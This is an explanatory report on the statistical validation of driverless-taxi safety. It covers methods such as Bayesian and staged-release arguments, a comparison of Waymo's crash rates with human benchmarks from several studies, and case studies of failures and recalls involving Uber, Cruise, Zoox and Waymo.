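Because crashes are far more common than deaths, the company could show in 1.6 million crash-free miles that its taxis crash no more often than people do. To conclude that they also kill no more often, it has to assume that their crashes are no deadlier than people's. But the taxis might avoid most parking bumps and occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed. If they crashed half as often as people but each crash was three times as likely to kill, they would cause 50 per cent more deaths than human drivers over the same distance.

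The company also has to count crashes the same way for its fleet and for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock suggest that the true human crash rate may be 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate. If so, a fleet that records every crash would look about twice as dangerous as it should compared with police figures.

The company can look for even more frequent events that come before a crash. ISO 21448 allows engineers to multiply the rate of such an event by the chance that it leads to harm. For instance, if a taxi detects a pedestrian late once in 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 late detections ends in a collision, it will hit someone about once in 10 million miles.

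The company could measure the first figure within weeks. The second takes much longer, and a figure from older software may no longer apply. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that engineers have no established method for adjusting an older figure to new software. Both figures are uncertain, so the company could establish each with 97.5 per cent confidence to be 95 per cent sure of the result.

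A disengagement occurs when control passes from the software to the safety driver. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses two years of California disengagement reports to plan how much testing a car needs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues think trends in disengagements are useful for planning but not for safety claims. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a calm one, and a company can reduce its disengagements by testing on easier streets.

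Records also need enough detail to distinguish between kinds of error. A log may show that a warning system made four errors without showing whether each was a missed hazard or a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that data without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to be cautious.

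Extreme-value methods estimate the crash rate from the closest near misses. Suppose that in a million miles the taxis come within 1.5 seconds of a collision 1,000 times, within 1 second 100 times, and within half a second 10 times. The count falls tenfold with each half-second, so extending the pattern to zero gives about one collision. This assumes that collisions are the most extreme near misses. That may not hold for a taxi that cannot recognise a person in fancy dress, because it would not brake or steer away, and so might hit one without having had any near misses first.

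### Starting with some confidence

The zero-failure formula leaves out what the company knew before the test. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the results, but the answer can depend heavily on how someone turns a vague belief into exact probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the company states only a few beliefs it can defend, and an analyst then finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

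Zhao and colleagues give an example in which engineers are 90 per cent sure, before any road testing, that their car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is a 10 per cent chance that the car is only just worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is as safe as the engineers believe start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. The odds must therefore increase by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million trouble-free miles.

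If the engineers are only 10 per cent sure at the start, the odds that the car is the good one are 1 to 9, and they need 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two. If the engineers were already 95 per cent sure, they would need no miles, so the authority has to examine the basis for their initial confidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a system's safety could come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately, and from how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini are doubtful about claims based on past projects. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes out of ten. *Towards more efficient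 quantitative safety validation of residual risk* goes further and recommends starting without any prior preference until engineers agree on a standard method for choosing one.

A death changes the calculation greatly because, in the least favourable case, the good car is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the company has built the bad one. With the same 90 per cent starting belief, the car would then have to drive about 1.6 billion miles to be shown as safe as human drivers under the formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper, compared with 435 million in the earlier table.

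### Releasing the taxis in stages

The company needs a large fleet to gather the evidence that would justify deploying one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem and proposes releasing cars on the basis of expected safety, careful engineering and feedback from the road. Salako and Muhammad describe a related method called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe driving at each stage justifies a larger next stage.

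Littlewood and Strigini's rule shows how quickly a fleet could grow if its driving record were the only evidence of its safety. After 10 million miles without a death, the chance of driving another million without one is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, but the chance of driving another 10 million without one is 50 per cent. If the authority wants at least a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies in the next stage, each stage can add at most a ninth of the distance driven so far.

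This limits the risk in each stage, but the risks add up. By the same rule, the company has only a 4 per cent chance of getting from 10 million miles to 275 million without a death. Better evidence at the start would improve those odds.

Small stages limit the harm if the company has badly misjudged its taxis. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, 10,000 of them would kill about 30 people in 275 million miles, which they could drive in six weeks. A hundred such taxis would probably kill nobody in that time, and the company might notice from minor crashes and late braking that something was wrong. But staged release works only if the company looks for those signs and someone has the authority to stop the expansion. If the first stages take place in dry weather on wide streets, they provide little evidence that the taxis will be safe when a later stage adds rain and trams. Staged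 release also puts the risk on the residents of the first districts, although everyone else learns from the results.

### A new city or a new version

The company's trouble-free miles in its old city show only how one version of the software performed on one set of streets. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because they had no way to measure how demanding each environment was. A description of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed to operate in, helps the company compare the two environments, but the company still has to know which differences affect reliability.

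Zhao and colleagues calculate how doubt about the new city affects the number of miles a company must drive there. The company in their example starts with the 90 per cent belief described above and has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. If it is certain that its cars will be no more dangerous in the second city, it needs no further miles. If it is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million miles there without a death, and if it is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a software update if the company is equally sure that the new version is no worse.

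The 170 million is more than the first city required because the company's strong initial belief was about that city. For the second, it has only the weaker belief that the cars will probably do no worse, and more driving in the first city cannot remove this doubt.

A record of safe moves to new cities can reduce the number of clean miles needed in the next one, but only slowly. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten American cities and was planning to start in London (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Suppose a company had moved ten times and could prove that its cars were never more dangerous after a move. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past projects, it could be 92 per cent sure that the same would be true of the next move, and Zhao and colleagues'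 formula would then require roughly 100 million clean miles in the new city. The company would need 98 successful moves to be 99 per cent sure.

Evidence about what an update changed can justify counting more of the old version's miles towards the new one. Engineers can run both versions on the same recordings and scenarios and examine every difference. If the versions differ only near roadworks, the old miles remain useful evidence about ordinary streets. A retrained neural network may behave differently anywhere, so it needs much more new testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an unchanged backup system might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the main software evolves, but an update may cause new kinds of mistakes that the backup cannot catch.

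The company can estimate its crash rate in a new city by dividing its existing record by driving conditions and reweighting it to match the conditions there. Suppose its taxis have one minor crash per million miles in dry weather and four in rain. In the old city, where it rains for 10 per cent of the miles, the average is 1.3 crashes per million. If it rains for 30 per cent of the miles in the new city, the company should expect 1.9, provided that rain affects the taxis in the same way on the narrower streets. It can check that assumption with supervised drives. It has no record of driving near trams, so it needs to collect new evidence about them.

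## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the only driverless taxi operator in the United States that has driven far enough, and published enough about its driving, for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do, though the size of the difference depends on which crashes researchers count and which drivers they choose for comparison.

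### How researchers build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, built their benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. They work for Waymo and published the study in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo uses the same method on its public safety page.

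The researchers begin with police records from the areas where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

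The researchers next adjust the human injury rate for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers divide the rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. They do not adjust the rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

Finally, they adjust for where Waymo drives. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight downtown, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3.5, but if Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 6.5.

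The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The researchers leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash isn't counted.

### Waymo's results

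Kusano and colleagues found that, over 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious injuries than the benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent) and the rate of airbag deployments was 91 per cent lower (76 to 98 per cent). None of the eleven crash types had a significantly higher rate than the benchmark, although a moderate increase in a rare type could easily go undetected at that mileage.

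Waymo extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in September 2026, as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported. The main types of injury crash were:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
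| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Overall, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate 74 per cent below it. If the national estimate of unreported crashes is too high for these cities, the correction makes the difference too large, but it cannot account for most of it.

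Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. With so few crashes, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. The count of serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot obtain the police report in time.

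The overall result has changed little as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types across companies, reports that Waymo's researchers had found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles of driving.

### A check by insurance researchers

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed from Waymo's count the crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

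The study started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm striking a car. Two more had no usable description.

The researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

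Waymo had driven about 50 million such miles in the period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. This is 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

That result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. After the first round of exclusions, 372 of Waymo's reported driverless incidents remained. If all of them counted, its rate would be 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because it sets scratched bumpers against crashes serious enough for a police report. If only the 25 clear "yes" cases counted, Waymo's rate would be 88 per cent below the human rate.

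They tested that judgement by checking which federal reports mentioned the police. The police were involved in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rejected cases. Teoh and colleagues conclude that they probably counted too many crashes rather than too few. But there are so many rejected cases that the three groups together contain about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If Waymo's driverless incidents followed the same percentages, about 83 would have involved the police, and its rate would still be 59 per cent below the human one.

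IIHS's 68 per cent is lower than Waymo's 82 mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction for injury crashes alone. Waymo's researchers also found a smaller reduction, 55 per cent, when they counted all police-reported crashes in their study of 7.1 million miles.

The two studies are not fully independent. IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and Waymo's page lists IIHS's chief research officer among its safety research partners. But IIHS chose the method and read the crash reports itself.

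The sample is too small to draw many conclusions about people outside cars. The 64 crashes included one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but the interval ran from 62 per cent lower to 3.7 times as high. The evidence that Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians and cyclists comes from the company's longer record.

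### San Francisco and Austin

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports results that vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin (the study itself gives 3 per cent).

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 560,000 miles. Two crashes are consistent with a true Waymo crash rate anywhere from 87 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

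The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss, because it comes from 25 crashes in about 16 million miles. Even so, allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anything from about 4 to 58 per cent. The result there also depends more than anywhere else on which human drivers are used for comparison. IIHS and Waymo both publish injury-crash rates for human drivers. The third column below shows IIHS's rate divided by 0.68, the adjustment Waymo makes for unreported crashes.

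| City | IIHS's human rate per million miles | The same, with unreported crashes added | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The IIHS and Waymo figures for human drivers are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high. IIHS measured human driving across the whole urbanised area, including quieter places outside the city centre, while Waymo's researchers weighted their benchmark towards the streets where its taxis drive most. The figures also cover different years, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

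Waymo's adjustment makes sense, since a taxi that drives mostly in dense traffic should be compared with a benchmark from dense traffic. But the adjustment relies on a model that Waymo's own researchers helped to develop, and the adjustment has a large effect on the results. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but 64 per cent below the figure of 1.87. An outside team could usefully check the adjustment street by street, using the data Waymo publishes on where its cars drive.

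### Counting insurance claims

A third approach uses insurance claims instead of police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same postal districts. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury, according to Waymo's summary.

The study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, so most of Waymo's advantage doesn't come from having newer cars.

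Insurers have a financial reason to record claims accurately, and drivers who never call the police may still file a claim. But liability claims don't cover every crash. If a driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, that driver's insurer normally pays, and no one files a claim against Waymo. The reduction in claims can therefore be larger than the reduction in crashes, even if every figure is correct.

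### What else could explain the difference?

Waymo's cars often drive empty, between passengers or on the way to a charging depot. In IIHS's sample, nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, so empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate even if they drive no better than humans do.

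Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag deployments in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent, the same as injuries, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the result.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Waymo argues on its page that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before its service caused a net increase in crashes. If Waymo miles replaced human-driven miles at present crash rates, the threshold would be much higher, because it would take more than five Waymo miles to produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. But the argument fails for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train, since that trip replaces no human driving.

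The roads also differ. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. IIHS excluded freeways for both groups but could not adjust for speed limits, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these areas. Slow streets have more junctions and pedestrians, but their crashes tend to be milder, so the difference in roads could favour either Waymo or the human drivers.

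Waymo chose cities with hardly any snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. It also contains little evidence about freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate human benchmarks for freeway driving, but Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison.

The record also reflects the work of people, not just software. In a confusing situation, a Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker, and the company says this help has allowed it to expand safely. Another operator with the same software but fewer or less experienced remote workers might have a worse record. This is hard to study with the federal data, which don't distinguish between a remote worker advising the car and one steering it.

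Finally, all these benchmarks describe average drivers, not careful and competent ones. Waymo's researchers have modelled an attentive, sober driver for use in simulations, but they have no crash rate for such a driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's reduction would still be 64 per cent against careful drivers, down from 82 per cent against average ones.

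### Have the cars driven far enough to judge deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths, and says its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It has simulated fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and they cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers cause.

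Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash and, apart from any case still marked "unknown", at most about three. The upper limit comes from Waymo's category of serious injury or worse, which includes deaths and contains about three crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another driver hit him and drove off. Human benchmarks include such cases too, so the crash counts even though the Waymo did not cause it.

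Teoh and colleagues list 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, includes freeways and predicts only three deaths. The formula from the previous section then gives the miles needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower:

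| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, against IIHS's human rate | Miles needed, against the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million | 275 million |
| 1 | 215 million | 435 million |
| 2 | 285 million | 578 million |
| 3 | 351 million | 711 million |

With one fatal crash, Waymo has driven enough miles to meet the target based on the local rate, but not the one based on the national rate. With two, it falls just short of the local target as well. The local rate better matches the roads Waymo uses, although it averages across areas that account for different shares of Waymo's miles.

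The figures in this table suggest that Waymo's cars are unlikely to be much deadlier than human drivers, but they cannot yet show how much less deadly the cars are, if at all. No row counts as a pass or fail, because nobody fixed the mileage and the permitted number of deaths beforehand, and Waymo's software changed during the period covered. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so the answer may become clearer within a year or so, at least for the fleet as a whole. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would still take billions of miles.

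### Crash reports without mileage

Researchers cannot calculate any of these rates for most other companies. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact, but not how far their cars drive. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

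NHTSA wrote its crash-reporting order to find defects, and the data are better suited to that than to making comparisons. Until June 2025 companies had to report any physical contact, so the database includes a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA has since set minimum levels of damage for reporting, closer to those for police reports. Two companies may report the same crash, as Cruise and its owner General Motors did. Some companies have also blacked out entire crash descriptions.

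In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, keep one up-to-date record per crash and forbid companies from blacking out whole descriptions. IIHS also wants standard codes for damage, since "minor damage" seemed to mean a scratched bumper in one report and possibly a broken windscreen in another. Reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

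Without official mileage for Tesla's early service in Austin, journalists compared the nine crashes reported in its first months with roughly 500,000 miles of driving. That gives about 18 crashes per million miles, more than four times the IIHS rate of 4.06 for human drivers, even though Tesla had employees aboard to monitor the cars.

Chance alone can't explain the gap. Human drivers would have about two police-reported crashes in that distance, and if Tesla's true rate were the same, the probability of nine or more would be less than one in a thousand. But the two rates measure different things. IIHS judged 78 per cent of reported incidents in its data too minor for a person to report. If the same share of Tesla's crashes were too minor, two would remain, and its rate would equal the human one. The share is probably smaller for Tesla, because the higher damage thresholds took effect around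 the time its service began.

The monitors may have prevented some crashes, which biases the figure in the opposite direction. The mileage is also an estimate. Nine crashes are a good reason for a regulator to ask Tesla for its mileage and full crash descriptions, but they can't support a precise claim that its cars are several times more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's first half-million miles in Austin also looked slightly worse than human driving, and its later record there looks much better. Tesla's record may or may not improve too.

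### From one operator to another

Researchers who lack mileage data can compare companies by their mix of crash types instead of their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports. A type of crash that a system avoids especially well makes up a smaller share of its remaining crashes.

Shares can mislead, however, because an operator with far more crashes of every type could have the same mix as a very safe one. Rear-end collisions make up about 17 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48 per cent of Waymo's, yet Waymo has only about half as many of them per mile. Their share is higher because Waymo's rates for the other types are, on the whole, even further below those expected from human drivers.

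The available mileage suggests that safety differs between operators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driving in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. The samples were small, about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. In IIHS's data, Cruise also had a larger share of crashes serious enough to report, 35 per cent against Waymo's 18. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

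Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or to places where Waymo has yet to drive. Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets of several large American cities. The taxi company planning its move to a city with trams can cite this record to answer the claim that no machine could do it. The authority would still need the company's own crash and mileage data, because its sensors, software and remote staff may differ from Waymo's.

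The authority could also use Waymo's results as a target for newcomers. If the best available service has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a newcomer with 2.5 would still beat Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, but its passengers and nearby pedestrians would face nearly four times the risk shown to be achievable.

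## Why do systems that passed their tests fail in use?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the company still filed two recalls between May and July 2026. One was for cars that could drive into floodwater, and the other was for cars that had driven into freeway construction zones. Such failures barely change a crash rate if nobody gets hurt, but the taxi company should study them because its own tests may rest on the same mistaken assumptions.

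The evidence about these failures is uneven. Government investigators published a detailed reconstruction of the oldest case, a death in 2018. For several of the others, there is a recall filing written by the manufacturer. These filings describe the fault and the repair but not the tests that missed the fault, so readers can usually only infer whether a better test would have caught it. Recalled driverless cars seldom go to a garage, because the company can change their software or restrict where they drive.

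### A situation the designers left out

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for jaywalking, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

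The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its engineers, worried about false alarms, had made it delay emergency braking for one second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm, planned a gentle slowdown and hit her at 39 miles an hour. Yet 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car had been 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 29 metres at the hardest braking the software allowed.

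Uber relied on a safety driver for emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), and rarely checked the recordings of its drivers. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

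Uber's fleet had already driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, which is about one five-hundredth of the distance Kalra and Paddock's formula requires. The local crash record would not have shown the risk either, since it listed no pedestrian injuries in ten years. But a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path, and the city had put up signs forbidding people to cross there, which suggests that some did.

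A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road would probably have exposed the fault. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is the company's own claim, but it suggests the problem was not especially hard to solve once someone had thought of it.

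Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, seems not to have allowed enough for smoke. One of its empty cars drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026, The Next Web reported in *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Zoox described the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had closed the road with cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under a remote worker's guidance. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars and released an update on 15 July.

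Zoox mentions the missing cones in its filing, so the software may have depended on cones to recognise a closed road, but the company doesn't confirm this. A list of weather conditions could easily include rain and fog but leave out smoke. Simulation would be of limited use, because the simulator would have to reproduce how smoke scatters laser light and hides objects from cameras. A smoke machine on a test track would be cheaper and more convincing. Firefighters asked to describe their work would probably have mentioned the smoke and the missing cones.

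### The car detected the hazard and drove on

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road in San Antonio, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a fault that may cause its cars to slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. The San Antonio road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour.

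The car would have passed a test that required it only to notice the water and slow down. Slowing down may be enough for water 5 centimetres deep but not for water 50 centimetres deep, so the pass criterion has to depend on the depth. Waymo doesn't explain why the fault was limited to faster roads. Its engineers may have been reluctant to stop a car in fast traffic, where the driver behind might hit it.

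Waymo's construction-zone recall may also have involved a bad choice between hazards. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a freeway lane and into the construction area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the first explanation is right, the cars could have passed separate tests of each hazard. The error would appear only when a car had to avoid something else beside a row of cones.

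Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses. American traffic law generally requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing, so nobody can say the situation was unforeseeable. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists breaches of school-bus rules among the problems robotaxis have had, but it doesn't explain them. Several different faults could produce the same behaviour:

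- The lights start flashing when the taxi is already beside the bus.
- Another vehicle hides the lights.
- The taxi stops correctly, then treats the bus as a parked vehicle and drives around it.

A test with one bus, already stopped and in plain view, would expose none of these faults. Any test that ended as soon as the taxi stopped would also miss the last one.

### What the car did after it stopped

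On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and ran over her with its left front wheel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from the investigation reports Cruise commissioned.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It stopped early because the trapped woman made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

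The car followed its design, which was to stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others, depending partly on which side had been hit. Cruise says in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and therefore pulled the car over. The design relied on the software correctly identifying the type of crash that had just happened, when the person was too low and too close for some of the sensors to detect.

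Experts disagree about how well the car behaved before the impact. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to examine the crash, concluded that the car could not have predicted the impact, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points to other findings in the same technical report. The car sped up while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone in time. It also had a clear view of the other car hitting her. Braking immediately when she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would still have avoided hitting her. NHTSA also knew of two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

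Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such collision in ordinary driving. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months, so a fleet of that size with the same fault could expect two to 20 such collisions a year.

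Targeted tests could have found the problem much sooner. Engineers could have put a dummy low in front of the car, let the car hit it, and watched for another ten seconds. But many simulated tests end at the moment of collision, because the system has already failed by then. Koopman quotes some Cruise staff dismissing the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". It is rare for a person to be hit by one car and thrown in front of another, but the more general case of someone lying under a car after a crash is easy to foresee.

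In May 2025, Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person right beside the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. The alert helps only if the car waits for the staff to check what happened.

### Why a test of one car can miss a failure of the whole fleet

Engadget reports that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis blocking traffic. When many cars stop together, the cause may be something they share, such as software, a mobile network, a map or a team of remote workers. A test with one car puts almost no load on any of these.

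Suppose the taxi company has 500 taxis and ten remote workers, and each request for help takes a minute. On a normal day each taxi asks for help once every two hours. That makes about four requests a minute, and the workers can answer ten.

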